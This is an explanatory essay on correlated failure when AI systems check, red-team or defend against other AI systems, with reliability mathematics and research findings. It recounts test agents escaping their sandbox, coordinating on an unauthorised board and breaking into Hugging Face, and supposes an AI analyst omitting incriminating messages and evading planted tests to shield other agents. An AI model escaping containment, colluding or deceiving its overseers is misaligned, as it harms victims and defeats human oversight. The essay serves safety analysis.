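# Correlated failure when AI is used to police problems created by AI

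## AI systems used against harms from similar AI systems

Companies, governments and researchers now use AI to catch other AI systems' errors, misconduct, forgeries and attacks. The system doing the checking and the system being checked have often learned from similar data by similar methods, and sometimes they are the same model. This raises a concern about correlated failure, in which two systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. A checking system with this defect can look reliable overall but perform worst on the cases where it is needed.

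In July 2026, AI was used on a large scale to investigate an attack by AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models, working as agents, could attack software, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents traded messages on an unauthorised board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was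 behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own test, and it disclosed this on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study risks from AI. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the agents' records, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that they used an agent that had taken part in the hack.

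The models in the test were language models, which are AI systems that developers first train on large amounts of text to continue it, and then to follow instructions. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. The attack involved two OpenAI models that presumably count as one family. An unreleased research model did most of it, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A checker is any person or system that judges what another system has produced or done, such as an accountant or a language model that grades another model's answers. A bad case that the checker lets through is a miss, and a good case that it flags as bad is a false alarm.

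Most uses of AI against AI fall into four groups. One is AI review of AI, in which a language model reads another model's work or records. For example, a software firm might have an agent write code overnight and a second model check the changes in the morning for mistakes and for signs that the agent rigged its own tests.

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that developers can fix the problems before others find them. In automated red-teaming, an AI model does the searching. For example, it might write ten thousand disguised requests for a poison recipe and record which ones the tested model answers. The danger is that the searching model may miss attacks that would work.

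Detectors are systems that estimate whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. A bank might run one on the voice of a caller who wants to move a large sum. In cyberdefence, a model might search a hospital's software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) before an intruder with a similar model finds them.

### The case for answering AI with AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a January 2024 interview with TIME that good AI systems could stop bad ones. Asked about powerful tools reaching people who would misuse them, he proposed opening the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said smarter, good systems would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do.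 The interviewer pointed out that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which would not exist if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans already have access to very powerful weapons, and that he thought guns were a much bigger danger than AI. This does not really meet the objection, because it accepts that the monopoly would be missing and denies only that this matters much.

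By September 2026 this idea was close to an industry position. In *The future is AI vs. AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported for the news outlet Axios that executives and researchers see more AI as the surest solution to a security crisis caused by AI. Researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, compared with the dozens the public had known about. One executive compared guarding against rogue agents to keeping a teenager in at night. A parent can forbid using any door or window and still not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. Since nobody can list every route in advance, the executives want AI to help write the rules, investigate and stop rogue agents, and build safer places to train agents. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced a platform for monitoring agents and quarantining them where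 necessary. He told CNBC that everyone had to hope the trouble was an engineering problem, because otherwise it could not be solved.

OpenAI and the victim, Hugging Face, came to a similar view of OpenAI's incident. OpenAI called for safeguards that work at the speed of the agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes a statement from Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asking for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

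Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Volume: people cannot keep up with how much AI systems produce and how fast they act.
2. Competence: AI checkers are good enough at the work for people to rely on them.
3. Parity: defenders can get AI as good as the attackers'.
4. Separate failure: the checker seldom fails on the same cases as the system it checks.

If all four premises are true, using AI to police AI is clearly sensible, and given the volume premise, it may be the only approach that can work. LeCun, Huang and the others argue for versions of volume, competence or parity, but they mostly take separate failure for granted.

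### Two kinds of critic

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, argued in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026) that using AI to police AI had just had a real-world test in the July incident and "came up short". His main evidence is that the AI analysts in the outside investigation sometimes took on the point of view of the agents they were investigating. But his conclusion is milder than his headline. He calls AI monitoring a fallback that falls short today, and he wants far more money for the tools, perhaps on a scale that only governments can manage. His objection is to the competence of current AI checkers, so better ones would answer it.

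Better checkers would not resolve the concern that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raises in *d/acc* (2025). He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology selectively, favouring tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying and that do not give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, which works the same whoever governs, early detection of viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. Buterin wants such tools because central authorities are often the source of the risk. He suspects that the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI are militaries, which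 governments would by default exempt from their own safety rules. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes power permanently.

Vitalik Buterin argues that defence should rely more on protecting potential victims and less on hunting attackers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems with goals of their own take over the world, partly agrees. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that protection is better where it is feasible, but answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible. For superintelligent AI, he sees no substitute for making sure that the most powerful systems are trustworthy. Defensive tools are also hard to distinguish from weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*,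 observed that most technologies are in some sense dual-use. A program that finds vulnerabilities is a particularly clear case, because the same list can be used to repair them or to plan an attack.

In the response Kokotajlo was answering, Buterin wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He rejects defences that work only if the right AI is the strongest one, but not defensive AI in general.

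### Volume, competence and parity

The July incident is good evidence for the volume premise. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 novels, so each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day. Hugging Face had less material, just over 17,000 recorded events, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

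People at OpenAI saw an early sign and the organisation did not act on it, so slow reading was not what let the attack happen. A team there had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the existence and meaning of the board were not apparent to the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July. They dealt with the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun calling such incidents "totally preventable" and blaming leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated computers in which developers run agents under test. A sound sandbox does not depend on anyone reading the equivalent of 10,000 novels. Although LeCun has also spoken of good AI against bad AI, the safeguard he points to here is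 not an AI.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that concentrating on containment alone is a "losing battle". Developers can harden it, but she expects agents to be much more capable in six months and to look for the remaining holes if their motives have not changed. OpenAI was not the only company with holes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

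So the volume premise looks true at the pace at which developers now run their agents, but that pace is partly a choice. OpenAI found that the main drivers of the incident were agents to which it had given an unusually large reasoning allowance. The company now talks about pacing capabilities where safeguards lag. Using AI to do the reading is also expensive. The investigators used $400,000 worth of AI at list prices in six days, at OpenAI's expense.

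Competence is harder to judge from one incident, because the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. At OpenAI, monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the break-in about a week late. That failure may reflect missing coverage rather than poor detection, since OpenAI lists gaps in the coverage of internal tests among the things it had to investigate. When the company later reviewed the records with its newest monitoring models, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had risen over the course of training. But OpenAI had first tuned those monitors to the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed, which made the task much easier than detecting such behaviour for the first time.

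Confidence in AI checkers has exceeded the evidence before. In *Yann LeCun*, an earlier TIME interview, LeCun vigorously defended AI's record against hate speech on Facebook, a record that had drawn intense criticism. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the July investigation, was more rueful about his own use of AI help and half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

A defender of the competence premise can fairly say that a checker only has to be better than what people would have without it, which for most of those transcripts was no reading at all. This seems right to me for triage, where a person follows up whatever the checker flags. It is much less reassuring where people treat the absence of a flag as clearance, because they are then relying on the checker not to miss problems.

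The attacker and defender were not evenly matched in July. The main attacker was a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Hugging Face did its analysis with a Chinese model that anyone can download, because the American models it tried first had blocked the work. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) described the episode as fighting AI with AI. Usage rules restricted the defender but not the attacker. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* extends the point to far more powerful systems. If LeCun's good AI obeys its owners, and they must obey the law, it may not be allowed to stop the bad one.

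Commentators disagree about how much it matters if defenders lag behind a hostile AI. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose, because the stronger system could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable, because an AI takeover would itself require years of building physical infrastructure. Buterin has doubts about whether a balance among many AIs would last. Nielsen quotes him calling it an "inherently unstable equilibrium", because the strongest system may improve itself and pull further ahead, and Nielsen thinks this is probably true.

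People may also fail to use the means they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem arrived. Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products. Still, the July case offers some support for the optimists. Hugging Face, using the weaker model, found the intruder, shut it out and rebuilt the compromised machines, though not before credentials were stolen. A defender knows its own systems and can close them, which may make up for a weaker model in ordinary break-ins.

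### Separate failure

Even if volume, competence and parity all hold, the argument fails if the checker can't detect the kinds of errors the checked system makes. In the example of the executive's teenager, handing the house rules to an AI helps only if the AI thinks of the bulldozer, and a second AI trained on the same text as the first may overlook it too.

LeCun's good and bad AIs may share weaknesses even though they are on opposite sides. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to think so in a comment under Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that even if the world had hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies instead of three to five, they would all be training AI with similar methods and similar data. Demski had in mind AI systems that join forces against people, but his point matters just as much when no system is hostile, because two models that learned the same mistake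 from the same text will both make it without coordinating.

Trying to match an attacker's AI makes correlated failure more likely, because the quickest way to do it is to use the same model or a close relative. The July investigation was an extreme case, since the investigators used an agent that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they do not believe the agent deceived them but have no way to confirm this. Even an honest agent might have read the records as the attackers did and found the same things unremarkable.

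Similarity can also help the defender. A model that resembles the attacker's may try the same attacks in the same order, which helps defenders look for vulnerabilities. The case for using AI against AI therefore depends on how often the checker misses the cases in which the other system has failed, and on what people can do to make the two systems fail on different cases. Knowing that the systems are similar, or that the checker is accurate on average, is not enough.

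## What it means for two safeguards to fail together

Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each stays silent in one fire in ten. If their failures are independent, knowing that one alarm stayed silent does not change the chance that the other did, so both stay silent in one fire in a hundred. If both stay silent more often than that, their failures are correlated. This can happen even if each alarm still fails in only one fire in ten, so testing the alarms one at a time would not reveal it.

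### The conditional miss rate

When one AI system checks another, harm gets through only if the system being checked (the producer) makes an error and the checker misses it. The rate is a simple product:

harm that gets through = producer's failure rate × checker's conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the fraction of the producer's failures that the checker misses. The equation holds whether or not the two systems are alike, but similarity can raise this rate.

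Take a producer that errs in 10% of cases. A checker that misses 10% of those errors lets 1% of all cases through as undetected errors. A checker that misses half of them lets 5% through. Someone comparing the two checkers by their overall accuracy might not notice the difference, as this example with 1,000 answers illustrates:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed, out of 100 | 10 | 50 |
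| Good answers flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 5 |
| Total mistakes | 55 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 1% | 5% |

Reporting misses and false alarms separately solves this problem, but only if the test contains the kinds of errors the producer makes. Suppose both checkers miss 10% of errors that people planted by hand. The producer's own errors may be of a different kind, and checker A might still miss 10% of them while checker B misses half. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore insists on measuring a checker against the errors of the system it will actually check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the miss rate on the producer's own errors by the miss rate on errors from elsewhere. The ratio is 1 for checker A, which indicates independence, and 5 for checker B.

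In practice, miss rates can differ a lot between sources of error. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, includes several kinds of false references. The models caught 92% to 100% of those designed to fool a checker, but only 66% to 73% of those generated by a language model. Someone who had tested the models only on the deliberate fakes would have expected them to miss at most 8% of false references, but they missed around 30% of the AI-generated ones.

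A producer's errors may be hard for any checker to see, so a high ratio does not prove that the checker and the producer share a blind spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models check the answers. The errors of strong producers were harder to detect than those of weak ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics step by step, contains signs of both hard-to-see errors and shared blind spots. All three models it examined as checkers found errors most easily in the work of the weakest of the three, which suggests that difficulty matters. But one of the strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worst at finding errors in its own answers.

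One way to separate the two explanations is to give the same errors to an unrelated checker that is about as capable. If it also misses half of them, they are probably just hard to catch. If it catches nearly all of them, the original checker probably has something in common with the producer.

The reason for a miss does not change the amount of harm, however. Suppose a developer improves a model so that it errs in 4% of cases instead of 10%, but the checker now misses half of the errors instead of a fifth. Undetected errors still occur in 2% of cases, so the system as a whole has not improved.

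### Two checkers in a row

A common response to misses is to add another checker. Let p be the conditional miss rate of each checker, assumed equal, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The formula follows from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the rate at which both checkers miss minus p², the rate expected if the checkers were independent. Because both checkers miss with probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and the product of their standard deviations is also p(1 − p). The correlation r is the covariance divided by that product, so the covariance is r·p(1 − p). Adding p² gives the rate at which both checkers miss.

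Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors (p = 0.1). If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 1% of errors get past both. If r = 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second checker then misses 55% of the errors the first let through, so adding it cuts total misses from 10% to 5.5% instead of to 1%.

Correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors and r is again 0.5, about 0.5% of errors get past both, which is 50 times the 0.01% found by multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent. The factor was 5.5 for the weaker checkers, though the better pair is still much safer.

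At r = 1 the formula reduces to p, and the extra checker adds nothing. Exact copies of a program do not always reach this limit, even though they share every flaw. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. This arrangement survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many faults appeared only in a particular state of the machine, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. A language model can likewise give different verdicts when run twice on the same answer. Han uses this variation to estimate r for repeated checks by one model, which requires only two verdicts on each of a set of known errors.

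### Why isolation does not produce independence

Two systems can fail together even if their makers never communicate. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. Safety engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study for NASA, that isolating the teams does not guarantee this.

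Their proof starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. It defines the difficulty of an input as the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs that teams might write for the task. If we pick two of these programs separately at random, the chance that both fail on an input of difficulty 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.5. The failures on any one input are therefore independent, and isolating the teams can guarantee no more than that.

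But users send many different inputs, so the rate at which both programs fail is the average of the squared difficulties. Independence would instead require the square of the average difficulty. The difference between these two quantities is the variance, so:

joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs users send are equally difficult. If difficulty varies, even programs written by completely isolated teams fail together more often than independence predicts.

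For example, suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and each of two safeguards has a 0.01 chance of failing on an easy input and a 0.5 chance on a hard one. Each safeguard's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%. If the safeguards failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on 0.059², or about 0.35%, of them. If they fail independently only among inputs of the same difficulty, the joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high. Nearly all of these joint failures occur on hard inputs.

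The same example shows why one program's failure is evidence that the other failed too. If a program has just failed, there is an 85% chance that the input was a hard one, so the chance that the other program also failed rises from 5.9% to about 43%. In the formula for two checkers, this is a correlation of about 0.39, even though the programs share only their inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee compare joint failure to tossing two coins in varying conditions. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in another, and the conditions are equally common, both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if their results were independent, even though neither coin affects the other. The excess is small because the chance of tails differs little between the conditions.

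Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, especially when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs cause no trouble for any program, and a typical program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time, but the actual rate is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher. Eckhardt and Lee, assuming a different spread of difficulty, calculated that a majority vote needed 17 versions of a program to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

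The theorem also applies to checkers, where difficulty means how hard an error is to spot. Two firms that built checkers in complete secrecy from each other would still both tend to miss the subtle errors. AI developers are much less isolated, since they train their models on much of the same text. Ghanem extends the argument to a model that writes code and a model that checks it. He expects a flaw that looks normal to the first model to look normal to a similar checker too, which makes the flaw both more likely to be written and more likely to be missed. He presents this as a hypothesis about security software, with a procedure for testing it.

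The theorem concerns averages over all the programs that teams might write, so it does not give the joint failure rate of any two particular programs. Two programs may, by luck, fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. People also can't normally measure how difficult each input is, because that would take a large number of separately written programs. But the theorem does establish that nobody can infer independence from the makers having worked apart, and experiments agree. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the failures of human-written programs overlapped too much to be independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same result from repeating their experiment with AI agents.

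*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. For example, if two teams fix whatever the same set of tests reveals, the faults left in both programs will tend to be those the tests do not cover.

### Methods that fail on different cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They gave each method of development its own difficulties, so that an input can be hard for programs written one way and easy for programs written another. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance:

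joint failure rate = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the smoke alarm example, that half of all fires smoulder and half burn with open flames. Type A misses 19% of smouldering fires and 1% of flaming ones, and type B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. With two type A alarms, both miss 1.81% of fires. With one of each type, both miss only 0.19%, compared with the 1% that independence predicts. Replacing one type A alarm with a type B alarm therefore cuts the share of fires that both miss almost tenfold, even though type B is no better overall.

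Even if the covariance is positive, mixing methods helps on average. A mixed pair can never have a higher joint failure rate than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because the product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. But a mixed pair can fail more often than the better of those two pairs. For example, a third type of alarm that misses 20% of smouldering fires and 90% of flaming ones is very different from type A, but the two together miss 2.35% of fires, which is more than a pair of type A alarms would miss. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, a manager choosing methods has to consider how reliable each one is as well as how much they differ.

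Negative correlation has been observed in practice, although it seems to be rare. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to a programming site before such models were common. The programs were written to solve three small mathematical tasks. On one task, about 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial AI models did.

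They then paired programs and counted a failure only if both failed. For this task, among programs that failed on average once in 10,000 inputs, pairing two programs written by humans cut the failure rate by a factor of 168. Pairing two written by AI cut it by about 3,340, and pairing one of each cut it by about 6,340. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 10,000, so even the mixed pairs failed together somewhat more often than independent programs would. In some other groups of programs for the same task, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would.

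That result should not carry much weight on its own. The three tasks are far simpler than reviewing an agent's records, and Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates for the most reliable programs are unstable, because a single remaining fault can dominate them. And the human programmers worked without AI, which is becoming less common. Still, the experiment is evidence that two sources of work can have different weaknesses, and that mixing them can work better than using only the source with the better average.

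### Failures that are easy to confuse with correlated failure

Inaccuracy and correlation are separate defects. Suppose a bank uses two detectors of cloned voices that each miss 40% of fakes, independently, so 16% get past both. A second pair of detectors each miss only 5%, but always the same 5%, so their failures are perfectly correlated. The second pair is safer, but adding a third detector that misses the same fakes would still let 5% through. Adding a third independent detector to the first pair would reduce the 16% to 6.4%, even if the new detector also missed 40% of fakes.

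A single point of failure is a part with no backup. If two unrelated models review a firm's code and one program releases whatever both approve, that program is a single point of failure. A bug that made it release everything would let out harmful code even if both reviewers had flagged it. This would not be a correlated failure of the reviewers, because neither of them failed. The firm could add a second program and require both programs to agree before releasing code. But if the second were a copy of the first, it would have the same bug, and the firm would have replaced a single point of failure with a correlated failure.

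Sometimes one system's failure causes the other's. A model might make an error in a set of accounts and attach a fluent explanation of the figures. A checker that would have caught the error from the figures alone might then accept it after reading the explanation. Ghanem describes the same danger for human reviewers, who lose their independence if they see the machine's verdict before reaching their own. A shared blind spot also makes the checker miss more of the producer's errors, so miss rates alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

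To test whether the explanation caused the checker to miss the error, the firm can remove the explanation and run the check again. If the checker then catches the error, the explanation caused the miss, and hiding it from the checker is a simple fix. If the checker still misses the error, the firm may need a different checker.

Deliberate coordination also differs from correlated failure, because it requires one system to act to help another get away with something. The agents in the July incident coordinated through their message board. Suppose an AI analyst later read those messages for the investigators and left an incriminating one out of its report. The investigators would receive the same incomplete report whatever the reason, but the omission would be a correlated failure if the analyst saw nothing odd in the message because it would have written the same thing itself, and coordination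 if it recognised the misconduct and left the message out to protect the other agents.

Testing is much less useful for detecting coordination than for detecting ordinary blind spots. A checker with a blind spot should also have it in a test, so investigators can find it by planting similar messages and counting how many the checker misses. A checker protecting other agents could report every message it suspects of being planted and leave out only the real ones. Its conditional miss rate in the test would then be close to zero, whatever the rate was in use.

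## When likeness to the attacker helps the defender

Two smoke alarms fail together when both stay silent, so likeness between them is a weakness. A contest with an attacker is different, because harm occurs only when the attacker succeeds at something and the defender fails at it. Similar systems tend to succeed and fail at the same things, which makes that combination rarer. The effect of likeness therefore depends on which two events must not coincide:

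| Use | Events that must not coincide | Effect of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of AI | The producer makes an error, and the checker misses it | Harmful if the checker has learned the same mistake |
| Red-teaming | Outsiders find a failure, and the red team has not found it | Helpful if the red team searches as the outsiders do |
| Detection | Someone makes a forgery, and the detector passes it | Varies with the method, since some detectors work by using the generator itself |
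| Cyberdefence | The attacker finds a vulnerability, and the defender has not fixed it | Helpful if the defender searches as the attacker does and fixes what it finds in time |

If a model that prepares a firm's accounts has learned an outdated tax rule, a checker that learned the same rule will overlook the error. Likeness helps when a defender only has to find what an attacker would find. Suppose an attacker uses a model to look for vulnerabilities in a hospital's booking system, and the model tends to start with the code that handles uploaded files. If the hospital runs the same model first, it will probably find the same hole and can close it.

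### Counting shared discoveries

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, offer a simple model of such a search. A system contains N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two searches are independent and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can expect to keep:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the share of vulnerabilities that the defender has not found. With 1,000 vulnerabilities and 100 finds on each side, the attacker keeps 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the two sides instead search so similarly that they share 70 finds, the attacker keeps only 30:

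| Vulnerabilities that | Independent searches | Similar searches |
|---|---|---|
| both sides find | 10 | 70 |
| only the attacker finds | 90 | 30 |
| only the defender finds | 90 | 30 |
| neither side finds | 810 | 870 |

The defender finds 100 vulnerabilities in each column, so the whole gain comes from finding more of the ones the attacker also finds. Its conditional miss rate, the share of the attacker's finds that it misses, falls from 90% to 30%. The two searches have a correlation of about 0.67, but the danger arises when the attacker finds a vulnerability and the defender misses it, and those two events have a correlation of about −0.67.

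Garfinkel and Dafoe were mainly interested in what happens as both sides search more. If the searches are independent and equally productive, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds rises from 90 when each side finds 100 to a peak of 250 when each finds 500, then falls back to 90 when each finds 900. Better tools for everyone could therefore help attackers for some time before they help defenders. Likeness reduces this danger. If each side found 500 flaws and 70% of them were the same, the attacker would be left with 150 instead of 250. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, which would favour the defender.

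People who maintain open-source software now see some overlap in the bugs reported to them. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that if someone had found a vulnerability with a language model, others could easily find it too. Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that maybe a third of its valid security bugs arrive in more than one report. But Peter Gutmann (2026) noted in the same discussion that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave him at least some different answers when he repeated a query, so using the same model does not guarantee the same results.

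### Searching too late and fixing too slowly

In the example, the attacker keeps only 30 vulnerabilities because the defender fixes all 70 shared ones before the attacker can use them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat each vulnerability as a race in which both sides work at a steady average rate:

chance that the attacker wins = attacker's rate / (attacker's rate + defender's rate)

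The defender's rate covers both finding a vulnerability and neutralising it. If the attacker's rate is the same, the attacker finds about 35 of the 70 shared vulnerabilities before the defender neutralises them. The attacker can also use the 30 that the defender never finds, so about 65 are usable at some point. With independent searches the total would be 95, so likeness still helps the defender, though less than before.

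Searching the same way as the attacker helps even a defender who always comes second. The attacker can use all 100 finds for a while, but the defender will eventually take away 70 of them instead of 10. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a similar result from an earlier model of the trade in undisclosed vulnerabilities, by Katie Moussouris and colleagues. Better search tools were worth more to defenders because they led to "bug collisions" with vulnerabilities that attackers had stockpiled.

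Defenders do better when they find vulnerabilities before attackers do. In 2026 Anthropic held back general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and shared it with partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. A head start matters more than quick repair because, in Majumdar and Chavan's model, faster repair after a break-in shortens the harm but does not make a break-in less likely for a given amount of effort by the attacker. Faster repair can still discourage an attacker who expects too little time inside to make the search worthwhile.

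A defender who runs the same model as the attacker could find the same vulnerability and still fail to fix it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems could exploit and repair the same 209 published memory errors. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 but repaired only 120. For 20 errors in which a program uses memory it has already released, it exploited all 20 and repaired 11. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, repaired slightly more errors than it exploited. In separate tests on unpublished vulnerabilities, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals after the defender had stopped the original one, although in some of those intervals the repair was unfinished.

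*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that defenders who attack their own systems with AI can reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it, because they have to turn each flaw they find into a change that is safe for a running system. Attackers don't have this constraint. A hospital, for example, cannot shut down its booking system at noon to install a repair.

A published repair can also help attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it may reveal a whole class of similar vulnerabilities in the software, and attackers may find the others before the vendor does. Slow repairs may also allow disproportionate harm. In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), vulnerabilities that take unusually long to be discovered or repaired can be exploited exceptionally heavily. If a defender quickly fixes 65 of the 70 shared vulnerabilities,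 the other five might therefore still cause most of the harm.

### Attackers who search differently

The defender gains this benefit only against the attacker it resembles. Suppose a person also searches the system in the example and finds 100 vulnerabilities independently of both AI models. The defender has fixed 100 of the 1,000, so about 90 of the person's 100 remain unfixed, however closely the defender copied the AI attacker. If the defender had copied the person's methods equally well, the person would have 30 left and the AI attacker 90. Which attacker the defender should copy depends on how likely each is to appear and how much damage each could do.

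AI models can also differ in which targets they can attack successfully. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* (2026) reports a test of AI attackers on 54 targets, in which the models that anyone can download together succeeded on 52 and the closed models together on 48. Only downloadable models, therefore, succeeded on at least four of the targets. A defender who searched for weaknesses using only the closed models would have missed those four, leaving them open to anyone who downloaded the free ones.

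Attackers may also choose to be different from defenders. In Bono's model, attackers direct their effort against the defences they face, so they invest in evasion when a defender excels at detection. If attackers learned that most hospitals searched their software with a particular AI model, they would have a reason to use a different one.

Understanding how the attacker searches can help even when the defender finds no vulnerabilities. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* describes a 2026 proposal for planting decoys, which are harmless pieces of code that look like a route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. An AI agent searching the code puts some of its limited effort into checking the decoys and finds fewer real vulnerabilities. The defender needs information that makes it easy to prove a decoy harmless, and an attacker with the same information could dismiss the decoy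 just as easily. The defender therefore has to predict how the attacker's agent will read the code and also know something the agent doesn't.

A model used for red-teaming may resemble the model it tests rather than the outsiders who will attack that model. If neither model recognises a new slang name for a drug, for example, the red-teaming model won't use the name in a request, but teenagers may quickly find the failure. Resembling the tested model helps only to the extent that outsiders also use a similar model to search for failures.

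The two kinds of likeness can also occur together, as when copies of one model write a program, search it for vulnerabilities and attack it. The copies may all overlook a flaw that a person might notice.

### Do AI attackers and defenders share blind spots?

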